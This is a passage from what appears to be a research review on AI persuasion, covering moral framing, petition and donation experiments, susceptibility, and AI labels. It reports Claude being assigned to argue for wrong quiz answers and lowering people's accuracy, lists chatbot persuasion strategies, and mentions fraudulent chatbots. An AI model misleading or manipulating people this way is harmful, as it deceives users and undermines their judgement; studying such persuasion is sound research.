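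The second experiment matched arguments to people's political party. Chatbots told some people why their own party's supporters favoured the policy, and told others why the opposing party's supporters were against it. Both approaches worked, and the first did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Every chatbot mentioned a party, so the experiment cannot show whether either approach was better than an argument that left parties out.

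The most favourable evidence for moral matching comes from Crabtree and colleagues. Their chatbot's tailored case for transgender rights raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question. When the researchers analysed the conversations, they found that closer matches were associated with larger immediate changes. The effects were much weaker a week later.

Crabtree and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they did not randomly assign how well the arguments matched people's moral values. The case for transgender rights may be easier to make in terms of care and fairness than authority or purity. People who value care and fairness most may also be easier to persuade on this issue, whatever the chatbot says. Closer matches would then go with larger changes in opinion even if matching had no effect.

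The defence study gives a reason to doubt that matching matters much. Its pro-increase chatbot was instructed to argue for a larger military budget from fiscal conservatism, but liberals responded about as much as conservatives did. Among conservatives, 48% raised their rating after the pro-increase chatbot and 26% after the neutral one, a difference of about 23 percentage points. Among liberals, the shares were 37% and 13%, a difference of about 24 points.

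## What moves people to act

The chatbots that argued about kidney sales and defence spending changed people's ratings, but people give up nothing when they change a rating. To sign a petition, they have to give their name and email address, and to donate, they have to give money. A moral argument that changes opinions effectively could therefore be poor at getting people to act, or the reverse.

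### Petitions, clicks and donations

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions together. They ran the first in September 2025 and the second in March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. Each person chatted with a leading AI model about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and child poverty. Persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

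The first experiment also offered other ways to help. People could give the organisation behind the petition part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and the chats raised the average gift by 8 pence. They could also click up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3 pence per click, and the chats added an average of 2.3 clicks. That effect depended partly on the child poverty petition, and could be due to chance when that petition is excluded. People could also switch the money to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the chats raised the share who left it with the petition's organisation by 11.3 percentage points. The chats seem to have worked better on quick, free choices than on those that took money or effort.

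People in the control group had the same chance to sign, but their AI never asked them to. The experiments had no condition in which the AI asked for a signature without arguing for it, so part of the effect may come from the request itself.

### Changing opinions without gaining signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chats that raised support the most also won the most signatures. Those chats should have won the most if people sign because an argument has changed their minds.

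The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions: five models, each with three kinds of prompt. The researchers estimated each condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. With only 15 conditions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight conditions, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Chance errors in the estimated effects also tend to pull a correlation towards zero, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. And because the correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, the people within any one condition who came to like the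 petition more may still have been the most likely to sign.

The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, prompts that asked for facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but they raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). In the second experiment, asking for facts was among the best approaches at raising support and the worst at winning signatures.

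Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives persuasion on attitudes but not on behaviour. Using facts gave a chatbot a clear advantage over other persuasive approaches in changing opinions, but not in getting signatures. Fact-heavy chats still raised signing by about 12 and 16 points compared with chats about something else.

### Converting opponents and mobilizing supporters

The most likely explanation is that the changes in opinion and the extra signatures came largely from different people. The chats raised support mainly among people who did not already back the petition, and raised signing mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Because persuasion has a broader meaning in this report, "converting opponents" is a clearer name for the first.

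Suppose that 50 people oppose a petition, rating it 2 out of 7, and another 50 support it, rating it 6. A chat full of facts moves every opponent up to 3. Average support rises by half a point, but people who rate a petition 3 out of 7 still don't sign it. A different chat changes no ratings but gets 15 of the supporters to sign, raising the signing rate by 15 percentage points. Anyone choosing a chat for a petition drive by its effect on opinion would pick the first, even though only the second adds signatures.

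Facts are useful for converting opponents, who may never have heard the case. Supporters mostly accept it already, so another fact adds little. They may instead need a request, a plan or some confidence that one more signature matters. This fits broader research on behaviour change, in which giving people knowledge tends to achieve less than building skills or habits.

The split between supporters and others comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had little room to rise because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not account for the pattern.

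This limits what opinion studies can show about moral framing. Even if outcome-based arguments about kidney sales do have the small advantage that Sheen found, duty-based arguments could still be better at getting people to act.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies, each with its own system prompt and about 1,000 participants.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (points) |
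|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and outrage at injustice | About 19* |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | About 19* |
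| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how not signing would feel | About 19* |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | About 19* |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

\* The average for these four strategies, worked out from the overall effect of 19.7 points.

With groups of 1,000, an experiment like this can reliably detect differences of about 6 points. The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is therefore probably real, but the order of those in between could be mostly chance. The strategies' effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to get people to act is starting the conversation rather than choosing the right technique.

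None of the eight strategies was a plain duty-based appeal. Information on impact is outcome-based, since it depends on what a signature will achieve. Identity labelling resembles a virtue appeal. Commitment escalation comes closest to duty, because a person who has made a pledge may feel bound by it. But it relied on people's wish to be consistent, which is different from owing something to pigs or refugees. Emotional activation could appeal to duty if the injustice violated someone's rights, or to outcomes if it mainly involved suffering.

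### Duty and outcomes in gifts to UNICEF

The evidence on how duty-based appeals affect real behaviour comes from messages that people wrote. There was some reason to expect these appeals to work well. *From Ethics to Empathy* (Smith, 2024) combined 316 results from 53 articles and found that people's ethical judgements and intentions generally depend more on whether they think an act is right in itself than on what they think of its consequences. But that research covered how people evaluate acts, and a message may not change those evaluations.

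Balafoutas and Rezaei tested messages with real money in 2021 and 2022. Each of 2,426 Americans could either keep $3, or keep $2 and have UNICEF receive $3. Before choosing, each person received one of six messages, which another online worker had picked from a list. The list included the duty and outcome messages quoted earlier.

| Message | People | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 385 | 49.6% |
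| Outcome | 419 | 47.5% |
| Virtue | 401 | About 47% |
| Bare command to donate | 386 | About 46% |
| Advice to look after yourself | 423 | 41.8% |
| No message | 412 | 41.7% |

The duty message raised giving by 7.9 points compared with no message (p = 0.026), and the outcome message raised it by 5.8 (p = 0.096). As in the kidney experiment, it would be a mistake to conclude from those two p-values that duty worked better. That requires comparing the two messages with each other, using the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

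√(0.496 × 0.504 ÷ 385 + 0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 419) ≈ 0.035

The gap between the messages is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A gap usually has to be at least about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.8 to 9.0 points, so either message could be the better one. Reliably detecting a true gap of 2.1 points would take about 8,900 people in each group.

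The experiment doesn't show that adding moral reasons makes a bare command more effective, either. The duty message did about 4 points better than the bare command, but the standard error was 3.6, so the difference could be due to chance. The duty, outcome and virtue messages also overlapped, since all three mentioned helping those in need.

When Balafoutas and Rezaei controlled for people's characteristics, including their politics and moral values, the effects of both messages shrank and were no longer statistically significant. This is a reason for caution, but the adjustment could have removed part of a real effect. People answered the questions about their values after reading the message and making their choice, so the message may have affected their answers.

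How effective the messages look also depends on the comparison group. People who got "no message" still learned that another participant had decided not to send them one. In a later test with 200 people and no sender at all, only 34% gave. Every message looks more effective when compared with that later group, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the group at a different time from the others.

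There was little evidence to support sending outcome appeals to men and duty appeals to women. The outcome message raised giving among men from 36.0% to 48.6%, while the duty message produced the largest rise among women, from 47.2% to 55.5%. But the difference between men's and women's responses was only weakly significant for the outcome message (p below 0.10), and there was no clear difference for the duty message.

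### Guilt in donation conversations

People trying to persuade someone to donate usually use more than one strategy. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) examined 1,017 text conversations in which one online worker tried to get another to give some of their earnings to Save the Children. The researchers used three language models to label each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages as one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation, such as a greeting. A typical conversation contained four or five strategies.

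When the researchers grouped the strategies into 11 broad categories, none was clearly linked to giving, including norms, morality and values, which appeared in 72% of conversations. Among the individual strategies, attempts to induce guilt were linked to less giving. People gave in 33% of the conversations that contained such an attempt, compared with 56% of the others. Offers to do something in return, such as matching the donation, were linked to more giving (72% compared with 52%).

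This doesn't prove that guilt puts donors off. A persuader may turn to guilt only when the other person is already refusing, and may offer to match a gift once the person seems willing to give. The link between guilt and lower giving remained after adjusting for how positive and interested the other person seemed, but that is a rough measure of reluctance. The guilt labels are also uncertain. One model labelled 104 conversations as using guilt, the other two labelled 35 and 36, and all three agreed on only 16. Still, for each model, giving was about 23 points lower in the conversations it labelled as using guilt.

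Guilt is also a poor proxy for duty. The researchers classed it as a moral appeal because it works through obligation, but their typical example begins "Kids are dying from hunger every minute" and asks whether the listener wants to help stop it. By the test used earlier, that is an outcome-based reason, since it would lose its force if everyone knew the money would feed nobody. Someone can also appeal to duty without trying to make the listener feel guilty.

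### Messages about COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested moral messages about social distancing, wearing masks and washing hands. In March 2020, Bos and colleagues randomly divided 3,616 Germans into three groups. Two groups read a statement from a doctor who was treating COVID-19 patients, which was duty-based for one group and outcome-based for the other. The third group read neither statement. Everyone then said how much they planned to change their contact with others and their hand washing in the coming week.

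People who read the duty statement planned fewer contacts (p = 0.043) and more hand washing (p = 0.003) than the control group. The outcome statement had no clear effect on planned contacts (p = 0.35) and a weaker effect on hand washing (p = 0.07). Both statements raised support for government rules by almost the same amount.

Bos and colleagues describe the duty statement's effect on contacts as a 30% reduction, which is far too large. The estimate is 0.30 of a step on a 15-step answer scale. The average answer fell between the neighbouring steps for halving contacts and cutting them by a third. Moving three-tenths of the way from one to the other changes planned contacts by about 5% of their normal level.

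They also conclude that the duty appeal was stronger overall. But for both contacts and hand washing, the gap between the two statements was only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. If the difference is real, they offer some plausible reasons for it, including Kant's influence on German culture. Another is that an appeal to outcomes may prompt people to think about the burden on themselves, which is greater for avoiding friends than for washing hands.

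Other experiments found less of an effect. Bos and colleagues cite one that Everett and colleagues ran five days earlier with about 1,000 Americans. Duty, outcome and virtue messages had no significant effect on participants' plans for physical distancing, though the sample was much smaller and the messages came from a teacher or an education official instead of a doctor. Mourali, Benham and colleagues (2023), in *Persuasive Messages for Improving Adherence to COVID-19 Prevention Behaviors*, describe a larger effort in which Pink and colleagues tested 56 short messages and found no consistent effect from any of them.

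In a March 2021 experiment, Mourali and colleagues showed each of 3,668 Canadians one of six flyers. All six listed the same precautions. One added that following them was "our duty and responsibility", while the control flyer gave only basic information. On a scale from 0 to 100, intention to take the precautions rose by 2.6 points after the duty flyer and 2.1 after the control flyer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a flyer that asked people to protect the sick and elderly raised intention clearly more than the control did, by about one point.

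The control flyer also contained a mild moral appeal based on outcomes. It ended with the statement that the precautions "prevent the spread of COVID-19", which the duty flyer replaced with a sentence about obligation. The comparison therefore comes close to a test of duty against outcomes, and neither appeal was clearly more effective.

People's intentions averaged about 87 out of 100 before they saw a flyer, which left little room for improvement. Among the roughly 30% who began at 85.5 or lower, the duty flyer did work better than the control, by about 2 points for a typical person. These are the people a health campaign most needs to reach, but an outcome-based appeal might have moved them just as much. The flyers about vulnerable people, a young patient on a ventilator, and the sacrifices of health workers also had more effect on people who started low.

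None of these experiments observed what people did afterwards. Bos and colleagues point to phone data showing that Germans moved around less during the same period, which matches what people reported in surveys and suggests their answers were broadly honest. The data do not show that a message changed anyone's behaviour, because movement fell across the whole country and most people had never seen the doctor's statement. In the review of 47 experiments that Ajzen and colleagues cite, behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions. The duty flyer beat the control by only 0.03 standard deviations on intentions, so even if that difference was real, the effect on behaviour was probably too small for a campaign to notice.

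### Two meta-analyses of moral appeals

Single experiments on moral messages are often too small to settle much, so it is useful to combine them. Two groups published meta-analyses in 2026. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) summarises one by Xu, Mulder and colleagues, which found that moral appeals change behaviour by a small amount on average. They work better when they also mention that most people already comply, and when they stress what is wrong with not complying rather than what is good about complying. Pushy language makes them less effective.

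*Forced to face the truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, drew on more than 400 studies of moral reminders, including appeals and nudges. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice where about half of people would say yes anyway, that is an increase of roughly 12 percentage points. By the same conversion, the effects in the UNICEF experiment were about 0.16 standard deviations for the duty message and about 0.12 for the outcome message.

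In 12% of the studies, the reminder significantly backfired. If reminders never did harm, chance would produce such a result in at most about 2.5% of studies, so some reminders probably do make people behave worse. Xu and colleagues consider moral appeals unlikely to backfire and found no set of conditions in which the average effect was negative. The two findings are compatible, because an average can be positive even if some of the studies behind it found harm.

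Averages like these can also be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking success than a failure. In one well-known experiment, students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test. They claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled books, an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. Collins, in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?*, reports that when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others in the main analysis.

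### Approval and duty

Frohly and colleagues found that reminders about consequences were especially effective, while those about injunctive norms were more likely to backfire. This does not show that outcome-based appeals work better than duty-based ones, because an injunctive norm is not the same as a duty.

*The Mechanisms of Social Norms' Influence on Consumer Decision Making* defines injunctive norms as what other people approve of, and descriptive norms as what most others do. "Your neighbours think people should recycle" describes an injunctive norm, so it is false if the neighbours don't care. "You owe it to your neighbours to recycle" asserts a duty, and could be true even if the neighbours have no opinion about recycling.

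Injunctive norms and moral duties can exist without each other. If everyone in a town pours used oil into the river and nobody minds, no injunctive norm forbids it, but people still have a duty not to poison those who live downstream. Guests at a formal wedding may all disapprove of a man in shorts, though he has hardly violated a moral duty. The two often go together, and a message such as "people here believe we owe it to each other to get vaccinated" uses both.

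The difference may help explain why injunctive norms sometimes backfire. Hearing that others would disapprove can feel like pressure, and some people respond to pressure by doing the opposite. Xu and colleagues' finding on pushy language fits this idea. But any kind of moral reason can be given in a pushy tone. "Give now or a child will die" is outcome-based and much pushier than "I think we owe these children something."

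The categories in the meta-analysis also don't exactly match outcome-based appeals. People may learn something new from information on consequences, such as how much a charity would gain from their choice. A moral argument from outcomes adds the claim that the good result makes the act right. If the information accounts for most of the effect, adding it to a duty-based appeal might help just as much.

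### AI-written appeals and observed action

There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI argued for the same act by appealing to outcomes with some people and to duty with others, and researchers recorded what people then did. The closest studies each lack part of this design. Sheen and Lyu and colleagues varied the moral reasons but measured opinions, judgements and voting intentions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured real donations in a contest between Claude and professional fundraisers, but Claude appealed only to what donations achieve.

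Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, also measured real giving, in two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants read six short social media posts, each for a different charity, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. They gave slightly more in response to posts by GPT-4.5 than to posts by people. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science, while those in the second were members of the public who could earn money for raising the most. The instructions in the first experiment let both the AI and the human writers use emotion and any values they liked, so the results can't show which moral reasons led people to give.

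The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could reuse the petition set-up with two prompts, one limiting the chatbot to arguments about outcomes and the other to arguments about duty, and keep the facts the same as far as possible. A third group could receive only a request to sign, to test whether giving moral reasons has any additional effect. Researchers would need to report results separately for people who already support the cause and those who don't, since the best way to win over non-supporters may do little to get supporters to act. The main difficulty is sample size. The second petition experiment divided about 8,000 people among eight strategies. Splitting the same number between an outcome-based and a duty-based chatbot would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in signing.

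## Who is susceptible to AI persuasion, and why

Most of the effects described so far are averages. When a chat raises signing by 20 percentage points, only a minority of people act differently because of it. Campaigns and regulators would like to know who is in that minority, but there is much less evidence on this than on average effects.

### Susceptibility, gullibility and openness

Susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs or actions change in response to a given message in a given setting, so it is not a fixed trait. A retired nurse might ignore a chatbot's views on vaccines but follow its advice on pensions. Wording also matters. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US, in which evidence-based counterarguments left people more open to other views than emotional ones did, and a respectful tone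 also increased openness.

People can be susceptible to persuasion because they are gullible, meaning they change their minds without good reason, or because they are open to good reasons. Someone who stops believing the moon landings were faked after hearing sound evidence is susceptible to that message but not gullible. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo presented evidence to 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, and the participants' belief fell by about 20%. A study that measured only change in belief would count the people who changed most as the most susceptible, and those who ignored the evidence as resistant.

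Whether a person's new belief is true doesn't settle whether they were gullible or reasoned well. A person who gives up the moon theory only because the chatbot sounded certain was gullible and got lucky. Another person might accept a false claim because of an invented study that they had no way to check, and so reason sensibly from bad evidence. The two are hard to tell apart in one individual, but researchers can compare how far a group moves towards right answers and towards wrong ones.

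### A quiz with right and wrong answers

The quiz experiment mentioned earlier, from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, allows this comparison. Its 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 people who earned money for persuading them. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

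Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for right answers and 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
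| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude seems to have done more harm when misleading people (15.1 points) than good when helping them (12.2 points). But people who worked alone got only 29.8% of answers wrong, so honest advice had fewer answers to correct:

12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41% of wrong answers put right

15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22% of right answers lost

By this measure, Claude moved people towards the truth about twice as easily as away from it, and so did the human persuaders (26% and 11%). That suggests some openness and considerable gullibility. The difference may overstate how well people judged the arguments, because those who get a two-option question wrong are often guessing, and guessers are easy to move in either direction.

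When Claude argues for the right answer, the rate at which people follow it should equal their accuracy, but the paper reports 88.6% for the first and 82.4% for the second. The forecasting questions may explain the gap, if some events turned out differently from what the researchers expected. Using the higher figure would make people look even more responsive to honest advice.

Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, which would leave a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of this decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. The rate barely changed for people who caught a human persuader in the same way (59.1% and 60.0%). Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust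 Claude, since if knowledgeable people were just harder to persuade, the drop should have appeared with human persuaders too.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline, but the model's overall lead over humans was only 3.2 points and could be due to chance. The comparison is also weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

This 2025 result is for a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer models in the contest with elite debaters were far more persuasive, so the size of its lead is a poor guide to what current models can do. The fading may not carry over to newer models either, because people would have less reason to discount a model they seldom catch in a mistake.

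### Arguing back less

One explanation for AI's influence is that people don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's initial view.

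People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many described its position as hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing with a partner they think can't be persuaded.

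The experiments tested this account by altering one step at a time. When told that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when people had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. When everyone instead read a message they could not answer, Tomaino reports, the AI label no longer gave an advantage. These results are consistent with the account, and are much stronger evidence for it than a correlation between arguing less and changing more. But telling people that an AI can be persuaded may also make it seem less authoritative, which could reduce its influence for a different reason.

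At least some AI systems can be persuaded. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes experiments in which language models changed their stated agreement with a claim when someone argued with them, and changed it further over several turns. The people in Tomaino's experiments may still have been right that the chatbot they were talking to couldn't be persuaded, because it was instructed to persuade them.

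Participants in the contest between AI and elite debaters could only guess whether their partner was a person, so a tendency to argue less with AI can't explain much of AI's lead.

### What an AI label does

People might also listen to AI because they consider it fairer than a human opponent. In four experiments with about 2,100 people, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (*Receptive to AI*, 2025) showed participants a message that opposed their views and attributed it to either an AI model or a human. The wording was the same in both cases. People thought ChatGPT was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than either another participant or an expert on the topic.

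People also said they were more receptive to the opposing view on vaccination and gun control when the message came from AI. In the gun control experiment, they felt slightly warmer towards the other side too (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer"). However, the human sources in these experiments were a social media influencer and an advocacy group. People have good reason to be wary of both, so the difference may reflect distrust of them more than openness to AI.

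Being receptive here means being willing to consider a message, which is different from changing one's mind for good reason. In Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala notes that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate". A label that makes people listen to a sound argument could also make them listen to a false one.

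Other experiments have found that an AI label has no effect, or the opposite effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or named no author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the labels made no difference even though most people believed them (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). Boissin and colleagues also found no difference between AI and human-expert labels in conversations about conspiracy theories (PsyPost, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

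Ballot and colleagues found that labelling a chatbot as AI made it less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises their experiment, in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief fell by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person and about 7 among those who knew they were talking to an AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 9.2 points for the difference. The opposite result was also plausible, because people may feel less embarrassed when a machine corrects them.

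| Topic | Format | Human source | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Conversation | Another participant | More persuasive |
| Vaccination and gun control | One message | Influencer or advocacy group | People more receptive |
| Policies such as paying student-athletes | One message | Policy expert | No clear difference |
| Conspiracy theories | Conversation | Expert | No clear difference |
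| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Conversation | A person | Less persuasive |

The choice of human source probably explains part of this disagreement, as AI fares better against an influencer than against an expert. Tomaino's account also predicts no difference for the student-athlete messages, because nobody could answer them, but it does not predict the COVID-19 result. People may treat questions of fact differently from questions of taste, but no experiment here compared the two directly.

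In Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment, according to Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved closer to its view than those who believed it was human. This is sometimes taken as further support for an AI advantage. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs, so people may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had lost the argument and preferred to think they had lost to a machine.

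### Advice as a shortcut

A third explanation is that people use AI advice to save effort. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on outside aids, such as shopping lists, to reduce mental work. Someone reading a chatbot's argument might check it for obvious mistakes, find none and accept it as good enough. This would fit the earlier finding that people followed a recommendation about the footbridge dilemma as often when it came without reasons as when it came with them.

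If people take this shortcut, those who find a question hard should change their answers more. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, with 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants rated the sacrifice in the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale. They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud to an experimenter and rated the sacrifice again.

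| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Footbridge | 32.1% | 40.5% |

Older adults reversed their judgement more often, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge one. The study was too small to draw firm conclusions from the reversal rates. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.5 or more, while the percentages in the table correspond to odds ratios of about 2.1 and 1.4.

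People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment in both cases, and those with less confidence were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. The shortcut account predicts this, but careful people who see strong reasons on both sides would also be more likely to reverse, since one more good argument could change their minds.

Older adults who reversed their answer in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. The researchers found no such overall difference among older adults in the switch dilemma, or among students in either dilemma. Only one of the four comparisons met the 5% threshold (p = 0.05), and four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 19% of the time.

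Age is also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, because 84% of the students had used one and only 12% of the older adults had. Every participant saw a counterargument, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answer just because an experimenter asked again. A reversal could also be as small as a move from 3 to 4 on a six-point scale.

### Trust, knowledge and prior opinion

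Results are mixed on whether people who trust AI are easier for it to persuade. In Tamura and colleagues' study, neither trust in AI nor having used a language model predicted who reversed. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people who changed their opinions more tended to trust language models more, and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also scored higher on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. This last result doesn't fit the shortcut account well, because people who like mental effort should rely less on shortcuts. The word "only" in the title is too strong, because the paper reports associations between traits and opinion change.

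A charity experiment shows that such associations can mislead. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk with one of eight chatbots that differed in personality. People who found their chatbot more trustworthy and competent were more likely to donate. Yet the pessimistic chatbots, which people trusted less, tended to bring in more money, so making a chatbot seem more trustworthy would not necessarily have raised donations. Similarly, people's distrust of outcome-based advisers doesn't reliably predict whose advice they follow.

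Knowledge may offer some protection. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable in the election experiments. According to Science News, people familiar with how AI models work also seem less susceptible. This second finding doesn't conflict with Tamura and colleagues' result, because someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. But people who understand AI probably differ from others in education and other ways, so teaching others about AI might not make them equally resistant.

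Prior opinion has no consistent effect either. Walsh reports that the AI-written messages tested by Bai and colleagues moved supporters most. But in the levers study, the strongest combination of methods moved opponents far more than it moved the average person, and the petition chats raised support mainly among people who did not already back the cause. The type of message may explain part of the difference, since a short text may reassure supporters without answering opponents' objections.

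### Why subgroup findings are weak evidence

An experiment that is large enough to measure an average effect is often far too small to show that the effect differs between groups. Suppose that 2,000 people take part, half of them in the treatment group, and that opinions have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average effect is:

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

Now suppose that half the participants are old and half are young. Each age group has 500 treated people and 500 controls, and the standard error of the difference between the two effects is:

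√(1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.089

Because the uncertainty is twice as large, detecting a difference between age groups as large as the average effect would take four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size would take 16 times as many.

Real subgroups are often smaller and less equal in size. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that different persuasion methods generally had similar effects on people with the same starting view. But only 49 liberals read the generic message about teachers' political views, and 68 were in the matching control group. By the approximation used for the kidney experiment, that comparison could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. The groups of moderates in the defence study were even smaller.

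Researchers can also test many traits and report only the few that seem to matter. If they test ten unrelated traits and none makes any difference, the chance that at least one will still pass the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating in advance which groups they will compare. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they rightly describe its tests as exploratory.

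Large differences between individuals can be misleading too. In the quiz, some people followed Claude on 10% of questions and others on all of them. With only ten questions each, though, people would differ a good deal even if they were all equally susceptible. If everyone had a 67.5% chance of following Claude on each question, the standard deviation between people would be:

√(0.675 × 0.325 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.148

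That is 14.8 percentage points, compared with the 20.2 the researchers observed. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so chance alone could account for a little over half of the variance between quiz takers. The remainder suggests that people do differ, but much less than the range from 10% to 100% implies.

### Claims about vulnerable users

Current evidence does not support listing the kinds of people AI can easily persuade. For example, older adults may be somewhat more likely to reverse a moral judgement, but roughly a quarter to a third of the students studied reversed theirs too. A company that protected only its older users would leave many equally persuadable people unprotected.

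Even solid evidence that one group changes its views more would not show that the group is gullible. The trolley dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing one's mind about them is not an error. To show that older people are more easily misled, researchers could give the quiz to both age groups and test whether false arguments lower older people's scores more than younger people's, while honest arguments raise older people's scores no more than younger people's.

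Vulnerability also depends on what people stand to lose. A pensioner with £1,000 in savings may be no easier to persuade than a wealthy person, but will suffer far more if a fraudulent chatbot talks them out of £500.

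## What separates covert influence from open persuasion

Influence is covert when at least one of three things is hidden from the person influenced: its source, its aim or its method. A chatbot built for fraud works only while its victims don't know its aim. But plenty of harmless influence is partly hidden too, so secrecy alone doesn't identify fraud.

### Source, aim and method

A campaigner who posts AI-written letters for a carbon tax under an invented name hides only the source. Readers can still tell that the writer wants their support, and they can check the reasons. A source can also be partly hidden, as when a chatbot discloses that it is an AI but not that an oil company pays for it.

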